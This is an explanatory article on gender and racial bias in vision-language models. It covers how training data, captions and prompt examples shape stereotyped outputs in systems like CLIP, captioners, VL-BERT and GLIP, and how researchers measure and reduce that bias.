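# Gender and social bias in vision-language systems: how images and text each contribute

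## What vision-language systems are and what counts as bias in them

A vision-language model takes in or produces both images and text. Such models caption photographs, find pictures that match a search phrase, answer questions about an uploaded image and draw pictures from a written description. Developers train them on large collections of pictures and accompanying words, from which the models learn the names of objects and also patterns about people, such as who tends to stand at an operating table or a stove. Researchers call a model biased when its output depends on a person's gender or other social group in a way that it should not. People disagree about which kinds of dependence are wrong, and this affects how they test a model and what they accept as a fix.

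Vo's (2026) textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* reduces nearly every vision-language design to three steps: encode the raw pixels and words as lists of numbers, reason over those numbers, and decode the result into an output. A list of numbers that represents a picture or a text is called an embedding, and it is computed by an image encoder or a text encoder. Designs differ a good deal in where they combine the two modalities, image and text, which matters for bias because that is where a model links a picture of a person to a word.

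### Four kinds of system

A captioning model takes in a picture and produces a sentence. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014), in *Show and Tell*, built an influential early one. Its image encoder turns the photograph into an embedding, which enters the language part of the model once, before the first word. The model then computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, given the picture and the words so far, and continues until it produces a stop marker:

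p(sentence | image) = p(word 1 | image) × p(word 2 | image, word 1) × …

Training makes the model more likely to produce the captions that people wrote for the training pictures. Image and text therefore both influence each word it chooses. If the picture gives only weak evidence of someone's gender, the earlier words in the caption and patterns in the training captions can still lead the model to write "man" or "woman".

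A dual encoder processes an image and a text separately, with one encoder for each, and outputs a score for how well the two embeddings match. It does not generate text. The best-known example is OpenAI's CLIP, from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). A dual encoder can search a photo collection or classify pictures zero-shot, meaning without training examples for the task. To classify a picture this way, a developer types in some labels, and the model picks the one that scores highest.

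A chat assistant takes a picture together with a question or instruction and returns text. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes an early open example, LLaVA, which joins CLIP's image encoder to an existing language model. The encoder produces image features, Z, which a trainable matrix, W, converts into H = W·Z, a sequence of "visual tokens" with the same dimensions as the language model's word embeddings. The language model then processes these tokens alongside the words of the question. *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) lists a growing number of "native" models that take in images without a separate encoder, some of which also generate pictures. Without a separate encoder, it is harder to tell which part of a bias comes from the image side.

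An image generator works in the other direction, turning a written prompt into a picture. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that starts from random noise in a compressed version of image space and removes the noise over many steps. A text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings. At each step, cross-attention layers compare the unfinished picture with those embeddings, and the parts of the prompt that match best have the most influence on the next change. A decoder then expands the result into pixels. When a prompt such as "a nurse" doesn't specify gender, the model still has to draw a particular person.

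### Contrastive training and a worked example

Dual encoders learn by contrast, from pairs that belong together and pairs that do not. For CLIP the procedure runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of N pictures, each with the text that accompanied it. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, from a collection of 400 million.
2. Encode all the pictures and all the texts, and score every picture against every text. This gives N × N scores, of which N belong to true pairs and the rest to mismatches. With three pairs there are nine scores, three of them for true pairs.
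3. Check how much probability the scores give to each picture's own text among all the texts in the batch, and to each text's own picture among all the pictures. The lower these probabilities, the larger the error.
4. Adjust both encoders slightly so that true pairs score higher and mismatches lower, then repeat with a new batch.

SigLIP, a later family of dual encoders from Google, has the same aim but replaces the third step with a separate yes-or-no decision for every possible pair. The encoders learn what "nurse" means from the image-text pairs in their training data. If the word mostly accompanies pictures of women, training will tend to move its embedding towards visual features common in pictures of women, because doing so reduces the error.

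The score is a cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It equals the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths, where an embedding's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A value of 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions.

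Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this invented example uses two. The text "a photo of a nurse" has the embedding (3, 4), which has length 5, and we compare it with the embeddings of four portraits.

| Portrait | Embedding | Cosine similarity with "a photo of a nurse" |
|---|---|---|
| Woman A | (4, 3) | (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
| Woman B | (0, 1) | (0 + 4) / (5 × 1) = 0.80 |
| Man A | (24, 7) | (72 + 28) / (5 × 25) = 0.80 |
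| Man B | (1, 0) | (3 + 0) / (5 × 1) = 0.60 |

The women average 0.88 and the men 0.70. A researcher would read the gap of 0.18 as an association between "nurse" and women. This association holds only on average, since Woman B and Man A have the same score. The gap also depends on which portraits are chosen. If the women wore hospital scrubs and the men wore suits, clothing could explain the whole gap. Many tests therefore use counterfactual pairs, which are two inputs that differ only in the attribute being tested, such as the gender of the person shown.

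Much smaller gaps in similarity can matter when a model's scores are used to choose between labels. CLIP multiplies its similarities by a learned factor, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, before turning them into probabilities. Suppose a picture of a parked car with nobody in it scores 0.22 with "man" and 0.20 with "woman". At the maximum factor, the difference of 0.02 becomes 2, and the model assigns a probability of 88% to "man".

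### How bias gets in

The pictures may be skewed. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, call this representation bias and define it as the largest gap between a group's share of the data and a target share. If the target is one half and men make up 80% of the people shown, the gap is 0.3. They define a matching measure for the model's output, on the principle that a model should be equally likely to match an image to "man" or "woman" when the image contains no evidence either way. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, report that one version of the original SigLIP matched more than 85.5% of random images to "men" rather than "women", a representation bias of about 35.5%. The bias was 7.3% in the successor of the same size, whose training data they had filtered to reduce such skews. They also changed other parts of the training, so the filter may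 not account for the whole drop.

Text is a source of bias even without images. Developers usually train a chat assistant's language model on a large amount of text before connecting it to an image encoder. If that text mostly calls nurses "she", the assistant may write "she" about a nurse whose face is out of frame.

Bias can also come from how pictures are paired with words. A collection can contain equal numbers of men and women and still attach "pilot" mainly to the men. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues call this association bias and define it as the difference between how often a label occurs with one group and how often it occurs with everyone else. If "pilot" accompanies 3% of the pictures of men and 1% of the pictures of women, the association bias for that label is 0.02. Balancing the label may not be enough, because of what they call proxies. Cockpits look like machinery, so if machinery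 appears mostly with men elsewhere in the data, a model can still link pilots to men after the "pilot" label is balanced. Collections gathered from the web, the usual source of training pairs, can have all of these skews at once.

How much later training can weaken a bias depends on the kind of bias. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 CLIP models, switching between original and balanced data at different points. The models' general preference for "man" or "woman" followed whatever data came last, even when that was only the final 10% of training. The links between gender and occupation changed gradually, in proportion to the total time spent on balanced data, whether early or late. Short corrective tuning at the end therefore looks promising for reducing a male default, but much less so for reducing the association between nurses and women. Balancing the proxies as well helped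 reduce the default but made the occupational links worse, probably because the data could not satisfy all the constraints at once.

Tschannen and colleagues explain that builders of chat assistants commonly join a ready-made image encoder to a ready-made language model. In their tests, they kept the encoder frozen (unchanged) while training the rest. A skew in a frozen encoder passes intact into every assistant built on it, although the language model may learn to use the skew differently.

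The person who sets the task can also affect bias through the choice of labels. Radford and colleagues gave CLIP photographs of faces and a list of labels that included gender and race categories, three crime-related terms such as "thief", and four non-human ones such as "animal". CLIP assigned 35.0% of the images of children aged 3 to 9 to a crime-related or non-human category. When the researchers added the label "child" and kept the encoders and photographs the same, the figure fell to 4.3%.

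### Four things people call bias

Suppose a captioning model labels the nurse in each of 100 photographs as "woman" or "man", and 70 of the nurses are women and 30 are men. If every caption is right, 70% contain "woman", which accurately reflects an unequal profession. If the model instead gets all the women right but calls 14 of the men women, it has wrongly applied a stereotype to 14 people. Its error rates are also unequal, at 0% for women and 47% for men, and 84% of its captions contain "woman". If the training photographs had the same 70:30 split, the model's output is more skewed than its training data. This is called bias amplification, and researchers have measured it in real captioning models.

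These faults can occur separately. If a model mislabels ten of the 30 men and ten of the 70 women, it still calls 70% of the nurses women, so a check for amplification would find no amplification. But the model is wrong about 33% of the men and only 14% of the women. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) sorted the existing tests for image-tagging systems into five families, including comparisons of how often tags occur, comparisons of accuracy, and checks of what happens when one detail of a picture changes. They concluded that no single approach is definitive.

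Few people would defend the 14 wrong captions, but the accurate 70% is harder to judge. Some people think a model that reproduces the world's proportions is working correctly. Others think that repeating those proportions in a very large number of captions and pictures helps to keep them in place. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, a 2019 paper, traces disputes of this kind to differences in worldview. Someone who attributes the gaps between groups to unjust structures has more reason to want equal results across groups than someone who takes the gaps at face value. On this account, choosing a statistical measure does not settle the dispute, because both sides can find measures that fit their assumptions.

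Many tests leave that choice unstated. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025), a study of text-only language models, separates descriptive tests, which concern the world as it is, from normative tests, which concern the world as it should be. It adds a third category, correlation tests, which do not specify either, such as comparing how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". Of the 37 fairness benchmarks reviewed, 32 treated any difference between groups as unfair, and more than half were correlation tests. The nurse example with cosine similarities is also a correlation test. It detects a link, but showing that the link is bad requires a separate argument. Wang and colleagues point out that a model needs to represent the association between women and shopping to recognise it as a stereotype.

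Treating groups identically can also be a mistake. Wang and colleagues give the example of the compulsory draft in the United States, which applies to men and not to women. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) compares the question of whether to raise the representation of Black or white Americans among sewing machine operators with the same question about postsecondary teachers. It presents the first as a case for equal treatment and the second as a case for recognising a difference. That judgement is normative, and people can contest it. *BioPro* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to gender in vision-language models. A dual encoder that ignored gender altogether might be unable to tell a caption about a father from one about a mother.

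What counts as bias depends on the kind of system. A captioning model describes a real person, so its caption can be wrong about that person. Calling a male nurse a woman is an error even if most nurses are women. An image generator asked for "a nurse" has no particular person to depict, so accuracy can be judged only across many images, and only after someone has decided what proportions they should match.

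### Representational and allocative harm

A representational harm comes from how a group is depicted or described. Katzman and colleagues give the example of an image search for "doctor" that returns more men than women. The results affect how people think of doctors and of women, even though no one loses a job through the search itself. An allocative harm occurs when a group gets fewer opportunities or resources. This would happen if a recruiter used a similar search to shortlist candidates from their profile pictures, and women ranked lower and received fewer interviews. Katzman and colleagues consider vision systems less prone to allocative harms because people do not typically use them to distribute opportunities or resources. That seems fair for photo tagging but much less so for systems that analyze medical scans.

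Katzman and colleagues divide representational harm further. A system can stereotype a group, for example by tagging female doctors as nurses, or demean it, as Google Photos did when it tagged a picture of Black people "gorillas". It can erase a group, for example by failing to apply the tag "person" to people in hijabs. It can also reify a group by treating a shifting social category as a fixed fact that anyone can see in a face. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) measured five types of harm in one captioning system's output and criticised earlier research for leaving the term "bias" underspecified.

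A correct output can still cause representational harm. Katzman and colleagues describe systems that tend to tag men with their professions and women with their looks. Even if every tag is true, the pattern suggests that work matters more for men. Fixing one harm can also cause another. Removing all gender tags avoids reifying gender, but it erases gender from the tags of pictures where it is central, such as a picture of a women's suffrage march.

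### Whose gender, and which races

Nearly all the research on these systems sorts people into two genders and a handful of races, usually by appearance, and mainly for practical reasons. Web photographs rarely come with the subjects' own descriptions of themselves, so annotators or classifiers assign a perceived gender, which may differ from the person's own. Small groups also appear in too few pictures for stable statistics, and researchers reuse old categories to keep their results comparable with earlier work. Radford and colleagues gave comparability as their reason for using FairFace, but said they did not endorse such categories. FairFace is a set of face photographs with two gender labels and seven racial ones: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino.

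This scheme has no label for non-binary people, and transgender people get whichever gender label an annotator chooses. The seven races do not include Indigenous peoples or Pacific Islanders, and a person of mixed descent gets a single label. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that FairFace omits entire large demographic groups, "effectively erasing such categories". Averages can also hide poor performance on people who do fit the labels. A model may have similar error rates for women and men, and for Black and white people, while doing much worse on an intersectional group such as Black women.

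The labels also limit what an accuracy figure means. CLIP's gender classifications matched FairFace's labels more than 95% of the time in every racial category, but those labels are themselves judgements made from faces. Katzman and colleagues even list an apparently perfect gender tagger as a sign of reification, because appearance cannot establish a person's gender. Perceived gender is therefore a poor variable for testing whether a model has described a particular person correctly. But because much discrimination responds to how a person looks, it is a reasonable variable for testing whether a model treats people who look like women differently from people who look like men.

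## Image captioning: models that guess gender from the scene

Research on gender bias in captioning grew out of *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which studied two simpler kinds of system. One named the activity in a photograph and who was doing it, such as "cooking" and "woman". The other listed the objects in a photograph and the gender of the person shown. The study found that both exaggerated the gender patterns in their training data. Later work on captioning adopted its method of measuring this exaggeration and one of its two datasets, COCO, a collection of images of everyday scenes, most of which have five human-written captions.

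### Measuring amplification

For each activity, Zhao and colleagues compared the number of men and women shown doing it:

bias(cooking, woman) = women cooking / (women cooking + men cooking)

In the training pictures, women made up 67% of the people cooking and men 33%. When the trained model labelled new pictures, it identified the cook as a woman in 84% of cooking scenes and as a man in 16%. The gap between the genders doubled from 34 percentage points to 68, and the amplification for cooking was 0.84 − 0.67 = 0.17. The overall measure averages this difference across all activities, using whichever gender was more common for each activity in training. On the test pictures, the average was 0.042 for 212 activities and 0.040 for 66 types of object. Activities that were very skewed in training tended to shift the most.

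A model can end up more skewed than its data. Suppose 67% of the cooks in a set of pictures are women, and half the pictures show the cook clearly while the other half give no usable evidence of gender. In the unclear half, "woman" is always the guess most likely to be right. A model that guesses this way would predict women in 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 100% = 83.5% of the pictures. The real model's errors were surely messier, but guessing the more common gender whenever the picture is unclear is enough to produce a shift of that size.

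The remedy left the trained model unchanged and adjusted how its scores became predictions. Zhao and colleagues required the share of men in each activity across the test set to stay within 0.05 of the share in the training data. They called these rules corpus-level constraints because they apply to the whole set of pictures, not to any single one. Their algorithm labels every picture, checks the ratios, penalizes any combination that is too common, such as "woman cooking", and labels everything again, for up to 100 rounds. If a picture scores 2.0 for a woman cooking and 1.8 for a man cooking, a penalty of 0.3 changes the label to "man", while a picture that scores 3.0 and 1.0 keeps its label.

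This raised the share of men in the cooking predictions from 16% to 20%, still well below 33%. Across the test sets, average amplification fell by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the penalty adds no evidence about the people in the pictures, so it can correct the totals while mislabelling individuals. It also moves predictions toward the gender ratios in the training data, which are themselves skewed.

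### The snowboard and the person

In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) also objected that the method needs the whole test set at once and assumes that men and women appear there in the same proportions as in training. They wanted a captioner that could describe one picture at a time and choose "man" or "woman" from the person's appearance. Existing captioners often used the surroundings instead, writing "man" because there was a snowboard in the picture.

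Burns and colleagues started from the *Show and Tell* captioner and trained it further on COCO pictures whose captions mention a man or a woman, with about three men for every woman. The resulting baseline used the wrong gender for 34.1% of the women and 4.2% of the men. To find out what the model relied on, they blocked out each picture one patch at a time and recorded which patch most affected the gender word. In pictures of men, that patch was on the person only 40.4% of the time, so many captions that got the gender right did so by relying on something other than the person.

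Training the model on equal numbers of men and women left the error rate almost unchanged, at 12.85% compared with 12.83% before, probably because men and women were still unequally represented in particular scenes, such as those with umbrellas. Penalising mistakes on gender words ten times as heavily raised the error rate to 13.56%, partly because it discouraged the model from using neutral words such as "person".

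Their own model, Equalizer, adds two terms to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small.

The first term teaches the model to be unsure when it can't see the person. Burns and colleagues made a copy of each picture with the person's outline filled in with the picture's average colour. Wherever the human caption has "man" or "woman", the loss on this copy is the difference between the two probabilities:

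confusion loss = |p(woman) − p(man)|

The second term uses the original picture and rewards confidence in the right word. If the human caption says "woman", the loss is:

confidence loss = p(man) / (p(woman) + a tiny constant)

Suppose that, for an image of a woman, the model gives "woman" a probability of 0.5, "man" 0.2 and "person" 0.3. The confidence loss is about 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. If the probabilities of "woman" and "man" were swapped, it would be about 2.5. This loss depends only on the ratio between those two probabilities, so the model can still give "person" a high probability. Equalizer's full loss is the usual captioning loss plus ten times the confusion loss plus the confidence loss.

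| Model | Error rate, original mix | Error rate, equal men and women | Women called men | Men called women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.8% | 19.3% | 34.1% | 4.2% |
| Confusion loss only | 9.6% | 13.9% | 24.8% | 3.5% |
| Confidence loss only | 7.6% | 10.1% | 16.0% | 4.2% |
| Equalizer (both) | 7.0% | 8.1% | 13.0% | 4.6% |

Some of this improvement came from using neutral words, which did not count as errors. For women, captions with the wrong gender word fell by 21 percentage points, with about half of that drop replaced by correct gender words and half by neutral ones. For men, captions with the correct gender word fell from 75.1% to 59.0%, while neutral captions rose from 20.7% to 36.4%. The change for men is a loss only if a caption should state a stranger's gender.

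The gains were also uneven across scenes. Errors fell from 30.3% to 17.6% in pictures with umbrellas and from 27.7% to 18.1% in kitchens, but rose slightly, from 7.3% to 8.1%, in pictures with snowboards, the example in the paper's title. The training also weakened the default to male words without removing it. When Burns and colleagues masked the people in the test pictures, Equalizer still wrote about twice as many captions with male words as with female ones, compared with 3.45 times as many without the confusion loss.

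To test whether captioners guess gender from the scene, *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems* (2020) rearranged COCO so that the test pictures went against the gender patterns of the training pictures. Most captioners made many gender errors on the test pictures, especially for women. A captioner trained to focus on visual evidence of gender made significantly fewer.

### What the human captions add

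Image captioning models learn from captions that people wrote, and some of those captions name a gender that the picture does not show. Bhargava (2019), in *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models*, gives the example of a blurry figure doing a wheelie on a motorcycle. Three of the five annotators wrote "man", although the picture does not show the person's gender. For a distant snowboarder, two wrote "man" or "guy", two wrote "woman" and one wrote "snowboarder". The motorcycle captions are arguably worse for training, because when most annotators make the same guess, their captions look the same as captions based on visible evidence.

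Annotators also made mistakes when the gender was fairly clear. Bhargava counted pictures of one person in which four captions used one gender and the fifth used the other. The fifth caption was male in 77 pictures and female in 47, even though pictures with five male captions outnumbered those with five female captions by 5,058 to 3,012. If the majority was usually right, annotators mistook women for men more often than men for women. They were also more likely to use a neutral word such as "person" for a man than for a woman.

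A captioner also learns from these sentences what tends to follow a gender word. In the COCO training captions, 433 of the 2,658 phrases beginning "a man in a" continue with "suit". Bhargava found a captioner that wrote "a man in a suit and tie" for pictures with no suit or tie in them. The influence here runs in the opposite direction from the snowboard example, because once the model has written "man", the sentence so far can outweigh the picture. Bhargava's solution was to generate a gender-neutral caption first, then add the gender with a separate classifier given only the image of the person.

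Caption-based labels also affected the early measurements. In 2017, Zhao and colleagues labelled a COCO picture "man" if at least one caption used that word and none used "woman", and vice versa. Burns and colleagues reused those labels. For *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, a different team, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), had annotators mark the perceived gender and skin colour of 28,315 people in COCO pictures. When they compared the results with the older labels for 5,413 pictures, the two sets agreed on 66.3% and contradicted each other on only 1.4%. The remaining 32.3% could not reliably be given a single gender label, for example because the person was too small or the picture showed both men and women. The early error rates therefore partly measure agreement with annotators' guesses.

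The 2021 annotations also showed that lighter-skinned people appeared 7.5 times as often as darker-skinned people, and that only 226 of 15,762 pictures (1.4%) were of darker-skinned women. Among the people the captions described, race was mentioned for 0.54% of those who appeared Black and 0.03% of those who appeared white, which treats whiteness as the norm.

To separate wording from scenery, Zhao and colleagues matched 876 pictures of darker- and lighter-skinned people in similar scenes. With the people masked, an image classifier could not tell the two groups apart. They then trained a text classifier on the captions, using only the presence or absence of 100 common words, excluding racial terms. They scored it by how often it would rank a random caption from one group above a random caption from the other, so guessing would score 50%. It scored 61.8% on human captions and 62.8% to 68.0%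 on captions from six models. The differences are modest, the test set was small, and some differences are harmless, such as "road" appearing more with one group and "street" with the other. Still, the results show that similar scenes can get different descriptions depending on who is in them.

### Guessing gender from the rest of the caption

Error rates miss this kind of bias because they count only mistakes in the gender word. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, proposed a measure called LIC (Leakage for Image Captioning) that covers the whole sentence.

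1. Blank out the gender words, so that "a woman in a white dress" becomes "a ___ in a white dress".
2. In the human captions, replace every word that the captioner never uses with an "unknown" marker. People have larger vocabularies, and without this step the comparison would be uneven.
3. Train one classifier to guess the person's gender from the human captions and another to guess it from the model's captions.
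4. Score each set of captions. A correct guess earns the classifier's confidence in it, a wrong guess earns zero, and the average is multiplied by 100.
5. Subtract the human score from the model's score. A positive result means the model has amplified the bias.

If captions contain no clue to gender, the classifier is right half the time with a confidence of 0.5, so the score is 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25. Human captions scored about 39, so much of the leakage comes from the human sentences, and LIC counts only the leakage a model adds to this. Some of the leakage in human captions is legitimate. If women in the photographs wear dresses more often than men do, accurate captions will reflect that.

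Hirota and colleagues tested nine captioners and found that all of them added bias, as measured by LIC. OSCAR, the most accurate, used the wrong gender in only 1.4% of cases but had the second-highest LIC, at 9.2. Equalizer had the highest. Its two extra loss terms cut gender errors from 12.9% to 7.7% but raised LIC from 7.2 to 11.8. Hirota and colleagues' explanation is that these terms push Equalizer to commit to a gender, and it then uses words associated with that gender even for things that are not in the picture, such as a suit on a man who isn't wearing one.

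The finding that Equalizer performs worst looks more solid than the claim that every captioner amplifies bias. Hirota and colleagues repeated the test with different text encoders inside the classifier, and Equalizer was worst each time. But with one encoder, a fine-tuned version of the language model BERT, *Show and Tell* scored −0.8 and another captioner 0.3, which is practically no amplification. The second step of the measure, which masks words in the human captions that the model doesn't use, can also inflate the result. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, give the example of captions about changing a tire and changing a diaper. If the model uses neither word, both become "changing a [unknown]", and the human captions look less gendered than they were. Replacing missing words with close substitutes raised the human bias score by 4% to 6%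 on average, which reduces the amplification attributed to the model.

Hirota and colleagues also tried to separate the image's contribution to bias from the text's. They masked the person, the object most strongly linked to gender, or both, and scored the new captions. With both masked, OSCAR's score fell from 48.5 to 39.0, still far above 25. Their conclusion that the language model itself produces much of the bias goes too far. The classifier has to guess the gender of the person in the photograph, and a captioner can learn about that person only from the picture. If the captions still reveal gender, the masked picture must have contained clues, perhaps in the rest of the scene or the shape of the mask. The language model can then turn a faint clue into a strongly gendered phrase. Later studies of VL-BERT and GLIP measured the contributions of images and text inside the model.

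### Two directions of bias

LIC does not show whether the scene led to the gender word or the gender word led to the rest of the caption, and the two problems have different remedies. A captioner that writes "woman" whenever it detects a knife needs more training pictures of men with knives, while one that writes "knife" whenever it detects a woman needs more training pictures of women with other objects.

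Nair and colleagues built a measure, DBAC, that scores the two directions separately. Each score compares the strength of the link in the model's captions with its strength in human captions:

DBAC = (model − human) / (model + human)

The score, multiplied by 100, runs from −100, where the model has removed the link between gender and objects, to 100, where the model has made it much stronger. Across 13 captioners, the link from gender to objects was always weaker than in the human captions, but the link from objects to gender was stronger in eight. On this measure, the main problem is still that models guess gender from the scene.

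Equalizer again improved one direction but worsened the other. Compared with *Show and Tell*, it lowered the object-to-gender score slightly, from 27.4 to 25.5, but raised the gender-to-object score from −43.7 to −8.9. Nair and colleagues also tested BLIP, a newer captioner, while covering more and more of the person. BLIP too relied on the scene when the person was hard to see, and its object-to-gender score rose from 10.0 with the person visible to 33.4 with the whole area around the person masked.

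*Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023) presents a later system that addresses two kinds of error: guessing gender from the scene and guessing other details from gender. In the paper's examples, the system changes "a young boy riding a skateboard" to "a young girl" and replaces a wrongly described suit with a jacket.

### Examples in the prompt

Newer systems can pick up a captioning style without further training, through in-context learning. A user puts a few captioned pictures in the prompt, followed by a new picture, and the model continues the pattern. This raises the question of whether the men and women in the examples affect what the model writes about the next person.

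In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) tested six openly available vision-language models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. They gave each model two, four, six or eight examples, chosen in one of six ways: at random, only examples of men, only examples of women, equal numbers of each, examples with pictures most similar to the new picture, or examples with captions that best matched it. The models wrote captions for two datasets, predicted a pronoun and answered questions about pictures. In the pronoun task, the researchers compared the probabilities of "his" and "her" after a phrase such as "The doctor and".

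Their measure of bias is the error rate for men minus the error rate for women, so negative values mean more mistakes about women. Without examples, the gaps on COCO captions were tiny, from −1.7 to 0.2 percentage points. The 2018 baseline had a gap of about −30, though on a different and less carefully labelled set of pictures. The gaps were much larger for pronouns, so a model that looks fair in one task may not be fair in another. When the picture showed two people, such as a doctor and a patient, MiniCPM had a gap of −45.4 and Phi-3.5-vision had one of 35.9.

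When Phi-3.5-vision captioned COCO pictures with eight examples, the choice of examples shifted its bias, usually towards the gender those examples showed.

| Examples in the prompt | Error rate for men minus error rate for women (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −0.09 |
| Random | −1.01 |
| Men only | −1.88 |
| Women only | 2.14 |
| Equal numbers | −0.75 |
| Most similar pictures | −2.25 |
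| Best-matching captions | −2.35 |

The men-only result varied by about one percentage point between repeated runs, so the differences among the negative values are uncertain. The contrast with women-only examples is clearer. On both captioning datasets, five of the six models made more mistakes about the gender missing from the examples. The exception, Qwen3-VL, made few gender errors in any condition.

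The effect on pronouns was far larger. In pictures of two people, Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of the women after eight examples of men, and for 9.7% after eight examples of women. Phi-3.5-vision chose the wrong pronoun for 67.5% of the men after women-only examples, and for 9.4% after men-only ones. One plausible reason is that every example in a men-only prompt contains "his", so a model can continue the pattern without using the picture. The test also allows no neutral answer, whereas a caption can say "person".

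For question answering, Xiang and colleagues found that the way examples were chosen had almost no effect in the three models they tested. The gap varied by at most 1.82 percentage points. They attribute this to the answers, which usually don't involve gendered words.

Choosing examples similar to the picture being captioned is a common way to improve results, but it did not reduce bias. The COCO examples came from a pool of 538 pictures of men and 267 of women, so the closest matches were mostly pictures of men. Balancing the pool helped only partly, since the best matches for a given picture can still be mostly of one gender. Standard measures of caption quality did not reveal the bias. For example, CLIPScore, which rates how well a caption fits its picture, hardly changed as the gender gap changed.

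Xiang and colleagues also tried replacing the photographs in the examples with synthetic pictures generated from the same captions. The models then mentioned gender less often, so the researchers compared only the captions that mentioned it. The gap shrank for most of the four models tested, but usually by less than half a percentage point. The largest reduction, from 2.53 to 1.63, was for Phi-3.5-vision with eight women-only examples.

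## VL-BERT and GLIP: measuring the image side against the text side

Covering the person in a photograph shows that a captioner can pick up gender from other cues, but doesn't measure how much the picture and the words each contribute. Two later studies used models with simpler outputs and changed the picture and the text separately. One measured how likely VL-BERT, a model that processes a picture and its caption together, was to fill a gap in the caption with a particular object. The other counted the objects that GLIP, an object detector, reported in photographs that did not contain them. The GLIP study concluded that images contribute more than twice as much to the bias as text. Its numbers fit this, but the test removed much more from the pictures than from the text.

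### Filling in the missing object

Srinivasan and Bisk (2021), in *Worst of Both Worlds*, adapted a method for testing text-only language models. They gave VL-BERT captions such as "The man is drinking ___" and recorded the probability of "beer" as the missing word. They then divided it by the probability in a neutral condition and took the natural logarithm:

association(beer, man) = ln [p(beer | man) / p(beer | neutral)]

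The score is positive if the man makes "beer" more likely and negative if he makes it less likely. The neutral condition depends on which source of bias the score is meant to measure.

| Source of bias | Test condition | Neutral condition |
|---|---|---|
| Training on images and text | VL-BERT, no picture, "The man is drinking ___" | BERT, a text-only language model, with the same sentence |
| Words in the caption | VL-BERT, a picture of someone with a beer, "The man is drinking ___" | The same picture, "The person is drinking ___" |
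| Picture | VL-BERT, a picture of a man with a beer, "The person is drinking ___" | The same sentence, no picture |

For each source, the bias score is the association with women minus the association with men. Suppose VL-BERT gives "purse" a probability of 0.10 when the caption has "person", 0.30 when it has "woman" and 0.02 when it has "man". The association scores are ln (0.30 / 0.10) = 1.10 for women and ln (0.02 / 0.10) = −1.61 for men, so the bias is 2.71 towards women. The neutral probability of 0.10 cancels out, leaving ln (0.30 / 0.02). This does not happen for the first source, where the bias score is the difference between VL-BERT's preference and BERT's.

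Srinivasan and Bisk tested three pairs of objects: purse and briefcase, apron and suit, wine and beer. They used twelve photographs for each object, six of men and six of women. VL-BERT gave "purse" a much higher probability after "woman" than after "man", and the gender word also considerably changed the probabilities of "briefcase", "apron" and "beer". When the caption used "person", so that only the picture could show gender, VL-BERT gave higher probabilities to "purse" and "apron" for women and to "briefcase" and "beer" for men. The differences for "suit" and "wine" were smaller in both tests.

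Training on images and text mostly shifted these objects towards men. "Briefcase" became more likely than in BERT for both genders, but much more so for men. "Apron", "wine" and "beer" became less likely, especially for women, while "purse" became more likely for men and less likely for women. Since this comparison uses no pictures, the shift could come from the training photographs or from how people write captions.

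VL-BERT's association of purses with women could override a picture of a man holding one. Srinivasan and Bisk also show examples in which the model gave a higher probability to an object that fits the person's gender than to the object in the photograph. This is worse than a general preference, because the picture contains the right answer. But they do not report how often this happened, and six photographs per gender is a small sample. If the purses were easier to see in the pictures of women, that difference would look like a gender effect. The test of caption words avoids this problem by using the same photographs with each gender word.

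A larger test covered 40 objects that most of ten survey respondents had labelled as stereotypically masculine or feminine. Without pictures, VL-BERT's gender associations matched the stereotype for most of the objects. Most of the associations had also shifted towards men compared with BERT's. For example, VL-BERT still linked cats with women, but less strongly than BERT did.

The paper's tests changed the words and the picture one at a time. They show that either one can make a stereotyped answer more likely. They do not show which has more influence, or what happens when both point to the same gender, although the paper's subtitle says that biases "compound".

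### Counting a detector's false alarms

GLIP takes a photograph and a list of object names, such as "handbag . fork . skateboard", and finds those objects in the photograph. It has an image encoder, a text encoder and a set of fusion layers in which the image and text features repeatedly update each other. In *Images Speak Louder than Words*, Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran GLIP without further training on photographs of men and women from COCO and from PASCAL-SENTENCE, which has 20 types of object.

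Their bias score uses false positives. For each object, the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of photographs without the object in which the model reports it anyway. Weng and colleagues calculated this rate separately for photographs of men and of women, then added up the differences:

bias = sum over all objects of |FPR(object, men) − FPR(object, women)|

Suppose GLIP wrongly reports a handbag in 2% of photographs of men and 7% of photographs of women, a car in 6% and 3%, and a fork in 4% of both. The differences are 0.05, 0.03 and 0, which add up to a score of 0.08. Because the formula ignores the sign of each difference, a bias towards women on handbags cannot cancel a bias towards men on cars. Chance differences also add to the score, so even an unbiased model would score above zero.

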